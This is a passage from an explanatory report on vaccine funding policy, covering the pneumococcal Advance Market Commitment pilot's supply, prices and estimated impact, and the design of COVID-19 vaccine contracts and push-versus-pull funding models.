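The new supplier, the Serum Institute, took ten years to join the pilot. The WHO prequalified its vaccine, Pneumosil, in December 2019, and *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2020) reproduces the announcement of its contract the following June. The company received 5% of the fund. Usher (2020), in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, reported that two days after the signing, the donors moved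 the remaining money, $187.5 million by subtraction, to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines. The pilot closed in 2020, although the supply contracts run until 2029.

Over the whole pilot, manufacturers promised 175 million of the 200 million doses a year that the sponsors had wanted. GSK and Pfizer promised 165 million of the 175 million.

### Doses, coverage and prices

UNICEF ordered 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2012 and a peak of 164 million in 2016. Orders fell 14%, from 161 million in 2019 to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). Orders from 2010 to 2020 totalled about 1.16 billion doses. Gavi had hoped to provide 200 million doses a year by 2015, but UNICEF ordered only 133 million that year and never reached the target afterwards.

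Sixty of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine by the end of 2019. Coverage, the share of infants who receive the final dose, rose across all 73 from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018. It averaged 78% in the countries that had started before 2017. Much of the gap is due to India, by far the most populous of the 73, which did not start until 2017 and then only in five states.

A lower copayment might have brought India in sooner. Kremer and colleagues calculated that abolishing the 20-cent copayment everywhere would have been worthwhile if it had increased the number of children vaccinated by 5%, even if the donors had a very good alternative use for the money. India alone could have added about 53%, so a 9% chance of persuading India would have justified the cost. Abolishing the copayment would also have removed the market test, but that would have mattered little for a product so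 close to market.

Early supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), whose *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) drew on two evaluations that Gavi had commissioned. The shortage delayed introduction in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. MSF blamed manufacturers for building only as much capacity as their contracts required, and Gavi for basing those contracts on forecasts that were too low.

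Yet Gavi, in its summary of the pilot's final evaluation, says that the demand forecasts were too optimistic and reduced manufacturers' confidence. Both criticisms can be right about different years. Countries applied faster than Gavi had expected around 2011, but later India scaled up slowly and Nigeria needed fewer doses than planned. The money UNICEF held back for newcomers does not explain the early shortage, because UNICEF bought every dose that manufacturers offered for 2012 and 2013. However, larger contracts in 2010 might have led to larger factories by those years.

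Prices came down slowly from the original cap of $3.50. Pfizer made its first reduction in 2013, in return for Gavi's guarantee to pay for 80% of the doses it had contracted for the next three years. GSK's tail price fell to $3.05 in 2017, and from 2019 Pfizer charged $2.90, 17% below the cap, for vials holding several doses. Gavi expected all the cuts together to save $546 million over the life of the contracts. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for a similar scheme for tuberculosis drugs, says the $3.50 cap became the minimum price, which was true only at first.

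Other buyers paid far more. Lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 a dose in 2019, and the United States government paid $137.

### Where the figure of 700,000 lives comes from

Kremer and colleagues say the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The same number appears in Gavi's annual report for 2019, but as a projection. In late 2018, Gavi combined its own forecast of vaccine use with WHO and UNICEF estimates of coverage, and projected that vaccination would avert more than 700,000 future deaths among children by 2020. Gavi gets its estimates of vaccines' effects from a consortium of modellers run from Imperial College London. The commitment's original goal was to prevent seven million deaths by 2030.

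There is good field evidence that the vaccine works. In Kilifi, Kenya, researchers found that invasive disease from the strains the vaccine covers fell by 92% among children under five, and pneumonia confirmed by X-ray fell by 48%. Unvaccinated people there also caught less pneumococcal disease. In one district of Mozambique, X-ray-confirmed pneumonia fell by 85%.

These studies make a large number of averted deaths plausible, but they compare vaccination with no vaccination. Gavi would probably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine without the commitment, as it bought other vaccines. The figure of 700,000 therefore measures the effect of the vaccine, and the commitment accounts for an unknown part of it.

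### How much the commitment itself achieved

The pilot seems to have contributed little to research. The final evaluation drew on interviews with 71 experts and a review of more than 80 documents, and found no evidence that the pilot had sped up the development of vaccines already in the pipeline. This is unsurprising, since GSK's vaccine was approved before the sponsors signed anything. The Serum Institute's vaccine arrived during the pilot, and the reserved money may have encouraged the company, but Kremer and colleagues note that it also received substantial push funding. The evaluators gave the pilot more credit for a more modest innovation, the multi-dose vial, which made it easier to expand supply and lowered the cost per dose.

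The case for faster delivery is stronger, though the most common way of stating it is misleading. Gavi (2020) told its board that poor countries had introduced the vaccine one year after rich ones, compared with a typical delay of ten years. That one-year delay is measured from the arrival of vaccines covering more than seven strains. American children had been receiving the seven-strain vaccine since 2000, and Nicaragua became the first country to start under the commitment in December 2010, so the delay for pneumococcal vaccines as a group was about as long as usual.

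The first-generation vaccine, which covered seven strains, took nine years to reach its first Gavi country. Snyder and colleagues found that this lag almost disappeared for the second generation. According to *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*, the ratio of rich to poor countries using the vaccine was nearly nine to one for the first generation and about two to one for the second, after three years of the programme. But other programmes with the same aim began at around the same time, so Snyder and colleagues did not credit the commitment alone.

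#### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

Kremer and colleagues looked for a vaccine that Gavi had bought during the same period without an advance market commitment, and chose rotavirus from six candidates. They rejected three because they were old products, the yellow fever vaccine because rich countries did not routinely use it, and the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) because it goes to older children, who are harder to reach.

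The ratio of coverage in Gavi countries to coverage worldwide approached one almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that its manufacturers expanded more slowly.

They then estimated how many infants would have missed out if pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus pace. For each year from the second to the tenth after introduction, they calculated

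(P_Gavi / P_world − R_Gavi / R_world) × P_world × N

where P and R are the coverage rates of the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines and N is the number of infants in Gavi countries. To take invented figures, suppose the pneumococcal ratio is 0.9, the rotavirus ratio is 0.5, world pneumococcal coverage is 40%, and there are 80 million infants. The year's difference is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 80 million, or 12.8 million infants. Adding up the actual years gave 67 million, nearly half of the 143 million immunisations that the authors counted under the programme by 2018. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the gain is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

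The result assumes that the rotavirus vaccine shows what would have happened without the commitment, and there are reasons to doubt that. Snyder and colleagues warned in 2011 that a shift in funding priorities and early concerns about safety in developing countries had hindered the rotavirus vaccine's introduction. The final evaluation also acknowledged that pneumococcal disease killed so many children that demand for a vaccine might have been high even without the commitment.

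World coverage is also an imperfect benchmark. Many middle-income countries outside the programme had not introduced pneumococcal vaccine because they could not afford it. If they had adopted it sooner, the formula would have produced a lower estimate of the additional infants vaccinated because of the commitment, even if nothing had changed in Gavi countries.

Using any of the plausible alternatives to rotavirus vaccine for comparison would make the commitment look better, because their coverage was lower. The spreadsheet *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment* covers a longer period and puts average pneumococcal coverage at 49% over twelve years in the 54 countries that Gavi now supports. The final evaluation used three comparison vaccines (rotavirus, HPV and Hib) and concluded that the pilot had probably raised coverage.

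The conversion into years of healthy life is less certain. The benefit per dose comes from a 2011 study, but the burden of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the pilot, so later doses probably prevented less illness than the study assumed. The calculation could also understate the benefit, because it takes the date when the vaccine became available as given and leaves out any gain from bringing that date forward.

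#### The contract or the money

Even a perfect comparison with rotavirus would not show whether the design of the commitment mattered or only the amount of money. By the end of 2019 Gavi had spent $4.2 billion on pneumococcal vaccine, $1.2 billion of it from the donors' fund and the rest from Gavi's general budget. Ordinary purchasing on the same scale might also have persuaded manufacturers to expand. Snyder and colleagues raised this possibility in 2011, and nobody has since found a case that would settle it.

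Some evidence supports the design. The pilot's ten-year supply agreements were unique among Gavi's vaccines, and the final evaluation attributed the growth in supply up to about 2015 to manufacturers' greater confidence in demand. Long contracts are a plausible reason for a firm to build capacity, but Gavi could have offered them without a top-up.

Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual. But they argue that the commitment would have been worthwhile if there were even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because pneumococcal vaccination saved a year of healthy life for only $83 at the programme's initial prices. A rough calculation gives this some support. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the 67 million additional immunisations, the $1.2 billion subsidy would have bought about 1.3 million years of healthy life, at roughly $1,000 each. This is below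 the WHO's 2009 limit of $1,638 for a highly cost-effective programme in these countries, but about twelve times the cost of saving a year of healthy life by simply vaccinating more children, where supplies and clinics allowed it.

### Whether the firms were overpaid

Light, who had attacked the original proposal in 2005, kept criticising the commitment after its launch. In a letter to *The Lancet*, he wrote that the approach could not make new vaccines sustainably available to poor countries. Nina Schwalbe and Ibrahim El-Ziq, of Gavi, answered that the pilot was meant to secure an adequate supply at a capped price (Light, Schwalbe and El-Ziq, 2010, *GAVI's Advance Market Commitment*). A year later Light blamed much of a $4.1 billion gap in Gavi's budget on Gavi's own decisions, especially the commitment. Christopher Elias, who led the health organisation PATH, replied that there was "simply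 no justification" for making poor children wait for cheaper vaccines (PATH, 2011).

Light was right that the vaccine would be a heavy burden on Gavi's budget. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* reports that the vaccine accounted for about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, mostly to pay the tail price.

MSF objected mainly to who received the money. Pfizer and GSK had collected $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, for vaccines that were close to market when the pilot began. MSF (2020) compared this with the companies' $56 billion in worldwide sales of pneumococcal vaccines. MSF also quoted the Serum Institute's executive director, who had expected "maybe a few crumbs left for us". In 2007, MSF had argued for using the fund to bring in other suppliers.

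#### What the top-up paid for

The research on both vaccines was largely complete, so the top-up was mainly meant to pay for capacity. The fund offered $1.5 billion for 200 million doses a year, or $7.50 for each dose of yearly capacity. GSK's Singapore plant had cost about $1.40 per dose of yearly capacity. On those figures, the top-up was more than five times the cost of building the capacity, which looks like strong support for the critics.

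But the answer depends heavily on running costs. The $6.10 difference between $7.50 and $1.40 has to be spread over the ten doses that the manufacturer had to supply for each dose of yearly capacity, so the surplus would vanish if each dose cost 61 cents more to make than the tail price. The designers believed that one of the two firms had much higher costs, so the same terms may have been very generous for one firm and only adequate for the other. MSF says the sponsors lacked the cost information and expertise to negotiate a lower price.

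#### The designers' calculation

Kremer and colleagues reply that the right test is the lowest price at which a firm would take part, not manufacturing cost. That price could be well above manufacturing cost because the top-up might not cover all of a firm's capacity costs, and a low price for Gavi might lead richer countries to demand discounts.

They compared the actual price of $3.50 with a hypothetical $2. Let h be the years of healthy life that a dollar could buy in some other health programme. The lower price saves $1.50 a dose, which is worth 1.5h elsewhere. If the firms refuse, each missing dose costs 0.063 years of healthy life, but frees the $3.55 that it would have cost to buy and deliver. The lower price is therefore better only if the chance of refusal is below

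1.5h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

The main text of their paper gives this threshold as 4%, assuming that the alternative programme just meets the WHO's standard for high cost-effectiveness. Their appendix gives 1.5% under the same assumption. The appendix figure fits the formula, since a 4% threshold corresponds to an alternative costing about $650 per year of healthy life, well below $1,638.

| Cost of saving a year of healthy life elsewhere | Risk of refusal above which $3.50 is better than $2 |
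|---|---|
| $4,914 | 0.5% |
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The assumed alternative use of the savings matters more than the discrepancy. If the savings could have bought health at $100 a year, the threshold would be 55%. At $85, the top of the working group's range for bednets, it would be 83%, so offering $2 would have been sensible unless refusal was very likely. The designers' argument is strong if the money would otherwise have gone to an average health programme, but weak if Gavi could have spent it on something as good as bednets or more of the same vaccine.

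The calculation also assumes that the firms accept or refuse together. If only the high-cost firm had refused $2, the other could have made up part of the shortfall, and a low offer would have been less risky than the formula implies. But the calculation also leaves out the possibility that a lower price would have led firms to build smaller factories, which would strengthen the case for $3.50.

#### What the later prices reveal

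Both firms kept supplying at prices well below $3.50, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have joined for less. But because of hold-up, the later prices are weaker evidence of this than they appear. Pfizer sold at $2.90 in 2019, when its capacity was already in place, but it might not have built that capacity in 2010 for the same price. Its 2018 contract is better evidence, because Pfizer promised another 19 million doses a year at a tail price of $2.95, but that contract also included a top-up.

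The Serum Institute's price of $2 shows what a low-cost manufacturer could offer a decade later, with help from push funding. If the sponsors had reserved the whole fund for such a company in 2010, many children would have waited until 2020. A less drastic option was to pay GSK and Pfizer but bargain harder. MSF has since recommended that buyers require manufacturers to disclose their costs. Disclosure would have helped the sponsors set a price, if both companies had been willing to sign on those terms.

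## COVID-19 contracts and paying for capacity before a vaccine is proven

The pneumococcal pilot took three years to get from pledges to its first supply contracts, and it paid for doses sold over a decade. In 2020 governments wanted hundreds of millions of doses within about a year, and the vaccines did not yet exist. They signed advance purchase agreements with individual companies. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) found no true AMC for COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, called its programme for poorer countries an AMC, but the programme lacked the pilot's main features.

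Ahuja and colleagues suggest two reasons why governments avoided AMCs. First, government lawyers and purchasing officials were unfamiliar with AMCs and would have had to learn how they work in an emergency. Second, when vaccine is scarce, a country can offer a successful supplier slightly more than the AMC price and take the doses. The pilot had run little risk of this because the countries it covered had little money for separate deals and their demand grew gradually.

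### The American contracts

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US defence and health departments, backed six vaccines based on three different technologies. According to *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, the government made awards worth about $12.8 billion between March and November 2020, covering an initial 600 million doses. Officials expected some of the vaccines to fail and wanted enough doses even if they did.

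Pfizer's agreement came closest to pure pull funding. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses of the vaccine Pfizer was developing with the German company BioNTech, at $19.50 a dose, or $1.95 billion in all. The government would pay only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised or licensed the vaccine, and then only as doses arrived. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because of poor safety or efficacy results, the government could end the agreement at no cost.

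The other five companies received money before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. One of them, Moderna, was a biotechnology start-up that had never brought a product to market. According to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022), the government gave Moderna $430 million in April 2020 for trials and development, and by July had added $525 million for manufacturing capacity and the final trial. The April award included milestones at which officials would decide whether to continue.

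In August 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses from Moderna at $12.25 each, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. Moderna received the $12.25 a dose in instalments as it met production milestones, without waiting for authorisation. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so the bonus raised the price of the order to $1.525 billion.

The table combines GAO's figures for the first production awards, each for 100 million doses, with Bown's list of other awards.

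| Company | First production award | Other US awards in 2020 for trials, development and scale-up | When the government paid for production | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | None | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | $955 million | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.0 billion | About $910 million | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
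| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | $413 million | At milestones | None by the end of 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | $60 million | At milestones | None by the end of 2021 |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | $31 million | At milestones | None by the end of 2021 |

A milestone payment combines elements of push and pull funding. The company earns it only by completing a defined step, such as demonstrating large-scale production. But the government pays even if the vaccine later fails its trials, and such failure was the main risk in 2020. Based on the public terms, Ahuja and colleagues described the 2020 deals overall as primarily push funding.

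To limit its losses, the government reserved the right to end the Novavax and Sanofi agreements whenever it judged this to be in its interest, and would then negotiate payment for the work done. If Johnson & Johnson abandoned its vaccine, the government would pay in full for finished doses and in proportion for those partly made. Officials could therefore shift their reliance from one company to another as trial results came in.

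Paying early also gave the government some control. The five companies let officials into their factories, where they could see production problems. Each company also agreed that if it went bankrupt or stopped production for business reasons, it would license its technology so that another firm could supply the government. The clause did not cover a sharp price rise or a manufacturing failure. Pfizer, which had taken no development money, accepted neither condition.

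Pfizer also refused a "priority-rated" contract. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and the rating passes down the supply chain. Despite the government's promise to pay for finished doses, Pfizer later had trouble getting materials, perhaps because its rivals' orders came first. Its chief executive asked the government for help, and Pfizer's second American contract, signed on 22 December 2020, carried the rating.

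Bown cites estimates by the data company Airfinity that American plants had supplied the government with about 55 million doses from Moderna and 48 million from Pfizer by the end of February 2021. GAO reported that by 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses of all three authorised vaccines, and health workers had given 147.8 million of them. By the end of June, Pfizer and Moderna together had supplied the country with more than 360 million doses.

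Pfizer and Moderna are not a clean test of pull against push funding, although they used similar technology and won authorisation a week apart. Pfizer owned suitable factories and could spend $150 million of its own money making room in them, while Moderna had no commercial manufacturing. The Pfizer vaccine also had some push funding, because its co-developer BioNTech received €475 million from the European Union and the German government for late-stage trials and European manufacturing.

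Pfizer could also expect many other customers. When they announced the American order, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) already planned to make up to 100 million doses worldwide that year and potentially more than 1.3 billion by the end of 2021. The case is good evidence that a large firm with cash and factories will build at its own risk if buyers are waiting, but weak evidence that a start-up would. Ahuja and colleagues add that even Pfizer did not build enough to serve the world in 2021.

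### Britain and the European Union

Britain launched its vaccine taskforce on 17 April 2020, a month before the United States announced Operation Warp Speed. The European Union began procurement on 18 June. Timing mattered because building capacity during the trials can save at most the time the trials have left to run. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that early investment would bring deliveries forward by six months if buyers acted in early 2020, but by only three months for the leading vaccines if they acted later that year.

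Britain and the United States both invested heavily in vaccines before knowing whether they would work, and spread their orders across several of them. Both countries put supply chain and logistics experts on their purchasing teams. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) found that the European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 member states, had started without first considering which skills its negotiators needed.

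The Commission signed 11 contracts between August 2020 and November 2021, for up to 4.6 billion doses at an expected cost of about €71 billion. Eight were advance purchase agreements, which combined a promise to buy with a down payment towards development and production. The down payment counted towards the price if regulators approved the vaccine, but the EU might not recover all of it if they didn't. The down payment to Sanofi bought only an option on 300 million doses, and no member state had to use it.

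By the end of 2021 the Commission had made down payments of €2.55 billion, less than 4% of the expected total, partly because it signed the three other contracts after approval and paid nothing in advance on them. Still, the EU relied more on the promise of sales than the United States did with any company except Pfizer.

In the first half of 2021, two manufacturers fell well short of their expected deliveries. Most of the contracts had no specific provisions for supply disruptions, so the European Commission had little leverage, and it took one company to court. The Commission fully analysed the production and supply chain problems only after signing most of its contracts, and it did not set up a taskforce to deal with those problems until February 2021. The contracts it signed that year were firmer about delivery schedules and the location of production. The delays were serious, but by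 the end of the year member states had received almost 952 million doses and had fully vaccinated 80% of adults.

### Why paying for capacity looked cheaper

The purchase promises probably did little to increase what a successful firm could earn, because prices were fairly close to the expected average cost and a company with a working vaccine during a pandemic would have found buyers anyway. Ahuja and colleagues think the contracts mainly reduced uncertainty. In earlier outbreaks, governments had promised money and then lost interest once the danger passed, leaving firms with investments they could not recover. A signed contract protected firms against this happening again, but gave them little reason to build a larger factory or build it sooner.

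Bonuses or penalties that reflected the full value of an earlier vaccine would have strengthened that incentive, but they would also have exposed developers to enormous risks. Developers don't control how quickly trial volunteers become infected, or whether an unexpected illness pauses the trial. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that buyers should instead pay most of the cost of manufacturing capacity directly, since that cost is easier to predict and to write into a contract. In return, buyers would get the right to purchase doses at close to the cost of production.

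They do not apply this argument to products that still need difficult research. For those products, pull funding has the advantage of attracting only firms that think they are likely to succeed. In a pandemic, the buyer also wants firms with a lower chance of success, because any of the leading firms might fail.

#### Three firms with private chances of success

In an invented example, three firms would each have to spend $100 million on capacity. Their chances of success are 80%, 40% and 20%, but only the firms know which is which. The buyer wants all three to build.

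With pull funding alone, the buyer must promise the weakest firm $500 million for success, because a 20% chance of that sum is worth $100 million, the cost of the firm's capacity. The buyer cannot tell the firms apart, so it must offer all three the same sum. The expected number of successes is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 1.4, so the buyer can expect to pay $700 million. Reimbursing all three firms for their capacity would cost $300 million. The other $400 million is expected profit for the two stronger firms, which would have built capacity for a much smaller promised payment.

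A mixed offer pays each firm $80 million up front and another $100 million if it succeeds. The weakest firm gets $80 million plus a 20% chance of $100 million, an expected $100 million in total, so it just breaks even. The expected bill is $380 million, made up of $240 million in up-front payments and $140 million for successes.

| Offer to every firm | Expected bill ($ million) | Firms' expected profit ($ million) |
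|---|---|---|
| $500 million on success | 700 | 400 |
| $100 million up front | 300 | 0 |
| $80 million up front and $100 million on success | 380 | 80 |

More generally, if the success payment is x and the up-front payment falls just enough to keep the weakest firm at break-even, the expected bill in millions of dollars is

300 + 0.8x

The 0.8 is the sum of the gaps between each firm's chance and the weakest firm's: 0.6 for the strongest, 0.2 for the next, and zero for the weakest. Pull funding is expensive here because the firms' chances differ, not because they are low. If all three had a 20% chance, a $500 million reward would cost $300 million in expectation, the same as reimbursement. Pull funding would also cost $300 million if the buyer knew each firm's chance and could offer $125 million to the strongest, $250 million to the next, and $500 million to the weakest.

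#### Leaving the firm with something to lose

Full reimbursement is the cheapest option in the table if only serious firms apply. But a firm with a 5% chance of success would lose nothing by accepting $100 million up front, and its entry would raise the bill to $400 million, more than the mixed offer costs. Under the mixed offer, that firm could expect only $85 million, so it would not apply.

A fully reimbursed firm also has little reason to control its costs, hurry, or stop work on a vaccine that is going badly. Ahuja and colleagues therefore wanted firms to bear some of the risk. As a rule of thumb in mid-2020, they suggested that governments pay 85% of capacity costs up front. The rest of the reward would be a bonus, open to any approved vaccine, for the first courses delivered after approval. In effect this was a small AMC on top of a large push programme. Only courses delivered within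 a short period would count, so a firm that waited for approval before building capacity would miss most of the bonus.

In *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022), Athey, Castillo and colleagues calculated the cost of such a scheme for five vaccines, each with $10 billion of capacity. The least promising vaccine had an 18.4% chance of success and would need a bonus of about $33 a course on 250 million early courses to cover its remaining $1.5 billion in costs. The whole programme would cost an expected $53.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for full reimbursement.

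With 15 vaccines, the least promising had only a 9.2% chance of success, so the bonus had to double to $66. The expected cost rose to $177 billion, while reimbursing all 15 in full would have cost $150 billion. The extra cost of pull funding grows quickly as a buyer adds weaker candidates.

Ahuja and colleagues found the same pattern in a worldwide plan for 18 vaccines, whose capacity would cost about $280 billion to install. They put the programme's expected cost at $350 billion with 85% of the capacity cost paid up front, and at $418 billion with more pull funding. They describe the second case as paying 60% up front, though its $196 billion of push funding is 70% of the capacity cost.

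These calculations depend on how uncertain success looked in the summer of 2020, when even the most promising vaccines in the model had less than a one in three chance. Four of the six vaccines that Operation Warp Speed funded eventually won American authorisation, and a fifth won similar approval in the EU. If buyers had known that nearly all of their chosen firms would succeed, they could have offered a much smaller reward for success, and pull funding would have cost little more than push. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have had better information than the model used. The case for push funding is strongest when the buyer knows little about the firms' prospects and needs even the doubtful ones to take part.

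### Why the cheapest scheme usually includes some pull funding

Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ask how a funder can achieve a chosen probability of at least one success at the lowest expected cost. Each firm in their model privately knows both its research cost, c, and its chance of success, p. The funder offers every firm the same terms: a payment R for taking part and a further payment x for succeeding. A firm joins if

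R + px ≥ c

Sayed and Snyder prove that the cheapest offer always includes some pull funding, unless the target is so high that the funder needs every possible firm.

To see why, suppose a funder offers only an up-front (push) payment and can spend slightly more in one of two ways. It could raise that payment, which would attract firms whose costs are just above the old payment, whatever their chances of success. Or it could add a small success payment with the same expected cost. This would attract the same number of extra firms, but they would be more likely to succeed on average, because a success payment is worth more to firms with better chances.

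Suppose that firms have an 80%, 40% or 20% chance of success, and that each is equally common. The extra push funding attracts firms with an average chance of 47%, and the pull funding attracts firms with an average chance of 60%. In general, if p is a firm's chance of success, the first average is E[p], the mean chance, and the second is E[p²]/E[p], which is higher whenever firms' chances differ.

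This argument applies only to the first small amount of pull funding. As the success payment grows, strong firms that would have joined anyway keep more of the money. The best offer then depends on how costs vary between firms. It includes both push and pull funding if costs follow an exponential distribution, with many low-cost firms and a long tail of high-cost ones. If costs are spread evenly up to some maximum, pull funding alone is best, as long as the success payment needed is no larger than that maximum.

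Sayed and Snyder also find that using only pull funding is cheaper than using only push funding when the funder needs just a few of the available firms, but that push is cheaper when it needs most of them. A reward for success, however large, won't attract a firm that is almost certain to fail, whereas an up-front payment equal to the highest possible cost will attract every firm.

The same reversal occurs with the three invented firms. If the buyer is content with an 80% chance of getting a vaccine, it can offer $125 million for success. Only the strongest firm will accept, so the expected cost is $100 million. Offering reimbursement instead attracts all three firms and costs $300 million. But if the buyer wants a 90% chance, and the firms' chances of success are independent, it needs all three. Pull funding then costs $700 million, while push funding still costs $300 million.

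#### What each model assumes the funder can see

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what the buyer wants. Ahuja and colleagues want to keep even the doubtful firms, which is close to the exception in Sayed and Snyder's result. The two papers also differ on what the buyer knows. In the simple model behind the case for push funding, the buyer can observe the cost of capacity and reimburse exactly that amount, leaving the firm no profit. In Sayed and Snyder's model, the funder cannot observe costs and must pay every firm the same sum up front. Firms with low costs keep the difference, so push funding also overpays some firms and loses part of its advantage.

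Sayed and Snyder's result requires only some pull funding, so a scheme that is 85% push satisfies it. Their model also omits Ahuja and colleagues' practical reasons for making the other 15% pull, since it has no bonus for speed and no firm can waste or divert its grant. Adding misuse of grants to the model would strengthen the case for pull, while adding firms that cannot raise money for the work, as Moderna might have struggled to do, would strengthen the case for push.

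If the buyer knows costs precisely, even a very small success payment can separate firms by their chances of success. In the invented example, the buyer could pay $98 million up front and $10 million on success. The 20% firm would break even, the 5% firm would expect $98.5 million and stay out, and the bill would be only $308 million. But a larger success payment gives the buyer some protection against mistakes about cost. If the 5% firm could actually build for $98 million, it would take this offer, whereas with $80 million up front and $100 million on success, it would join only if its costs were below $85 million.

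Such mistakes are likely. In *An Optimal Mechanism to Fund the Development of Vaccines Against Emerging Epidemics*, Snyder, Hoyt and Gouglas (2022) used a survey of vaccine firms to estimate the cost of final trials and a moderate stockpile, and found a mean of about $240 million with a standard deviation of $120 million. They assume that a funder cannot observe these costs or contract on the investment itself. These assumptions rule out push funding from the start.

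Their best scheme is an auction. Each firm states its cost, and the lowest bidders win the right to a payment if they succeed. The payment equals the lowest losing bid or the funder's maximum price, whichever is lower. A firm's own bid affects only whether it wins, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. When the benefit is as large as ending a pandemic, the auction sets a payment high enough to bring in nearly every available firm. They add that a funder could still use push funding for early steps it can verify and the auction for the rest.

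Christopher Snyder is an author of all these papers, so they are better read as answering different questions than as disagreeing. A buyer should rely mainly on push funding if it can audit the spending and needs almost every firm, but it has to use pull funding if it can check only the final result. Governments in 2020 were closer to the first case because they could send inspectors into factories and wanted several vaccines at once, although they knew less about costs than the simplest model assumes.

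### Contracts for doses and contracts for capacity

Most of the 2020 deals to pay for vaccines before approval specified a number of doses, a price and a date, according to news reports. Athey and colleagues point out that a supplier can fill a fixed order slowly from a small factory. As with a fixed subsidy fund, it earns the same revenue as it would with a large factory but spends less on construction.

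Suppose a country orders 120 million vaccine courses. A factory that makes 10 million a month takes a year to deliver them, and one that makes 30 million a month takes four months. A second country, next in line, would get its first course in the thirteenth month from the small factory or in the fifth month from the large one.

A delivery date helps, but a supplier under pressure from one customer can meet that customer's date by making another wait. Countries that think they have bought early doses may then have only a place in a queue. In 2021 the EU sued AstraZeneca over delayed shipments while the company filled orders in Britain. Late that year the United States gave up its place in line to help the African Union get Moderna doses sooner, but this did not increase the total supply.

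Under a contract for capacity, the buyer pays for a production line that can make a stated number of courses a month by a stated date, and gets first claim on the output. Once the buyer has enough, the line can supply other countries, which then wait less than if the buyer had ordered only doses. Moderna's bonus was less well designed, because it rewarded authorisation by a certain date and would have been the same whether the company could then make five million doses a month or fifty million.

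Bown asks whether American officials missed an opportunity in early 2021, when they knew the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines worked, to combine other governments' orders into new contracts that paid for more capacity. Instead, each government placed its own order and waited its turn. The United States had been the first country outside China to make 100 million doses available, but by the end of 2021 its plants had produced about 1 billion, compared with more than 2.5 billion in the EU and 1.6 billion in India.

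Contracts for capacity help only if more money can produce more capacity. If every bioreactor, filter and trained engineer is already taken, buyers compete for factories instead of doses. In 2020, many experts believed capacity had hard limits of this kind. Ahuja and colleagues doubted this, because capacity at the end of the year exceeded early forecasts and Pfizer said that earlier investment in its supply chain would have sped up its expansion.

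The American priority system may have made shortages worse. It let vaccine companies get materials before other buyers but did not let suppliers charge more for these orders, so a firm making scarce filters or bags had less reason to expand. Bown suggests the government should perhaps have subsidised these suppliers directly.

Paying for a factory does not guarantee usable vaccine either. The US government had supported reserve capacity at the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions since 2012, and in 2020 it assigned the company to make both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In March 2021 poor manufacturing practices forced the plant to close for four months. Contamination and expiry ruined about 195 million Johnson & Johnson doses and 105 million AstraZeneca doses, even though both contracts gave officials access to the factories.

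The government then paid Merck $269 million to convert its own plants. The plant that put the vaccine into vials took seven months to start, and the plant meant to make the vaccine itself produced nothing in 2021. A buyer that pays for capacity therefore has to define it as a production line that has passed inspection and is running at the agreed rate. The buyer also needs the supplier to commit to delivering doses by a set date, because a supplier with a finished factory can still run it badly or sell the doses to someone else.

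## Estimates of what more early vaccine capacity was worth

How much capacity governments should have paid for in 2020 depends on what faster vaccination was worth. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that value in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), soon after mass vaccination began. Most of them had also recommended paying firms mainly for capacity. They treated capacity as a way to vaccinate people sooner, and valued the time saved by the harm the pandemic was doing each month.

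### A trillion dollars a month

The International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world $12 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021, or $500 billion a month. Castillo and colleagues doubled the monthly figure to $1 trillion to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. The doubling is a cautious judgement. In their *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, they extended two broader estimates of American losses to the rest of the world and got $2.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion a month.

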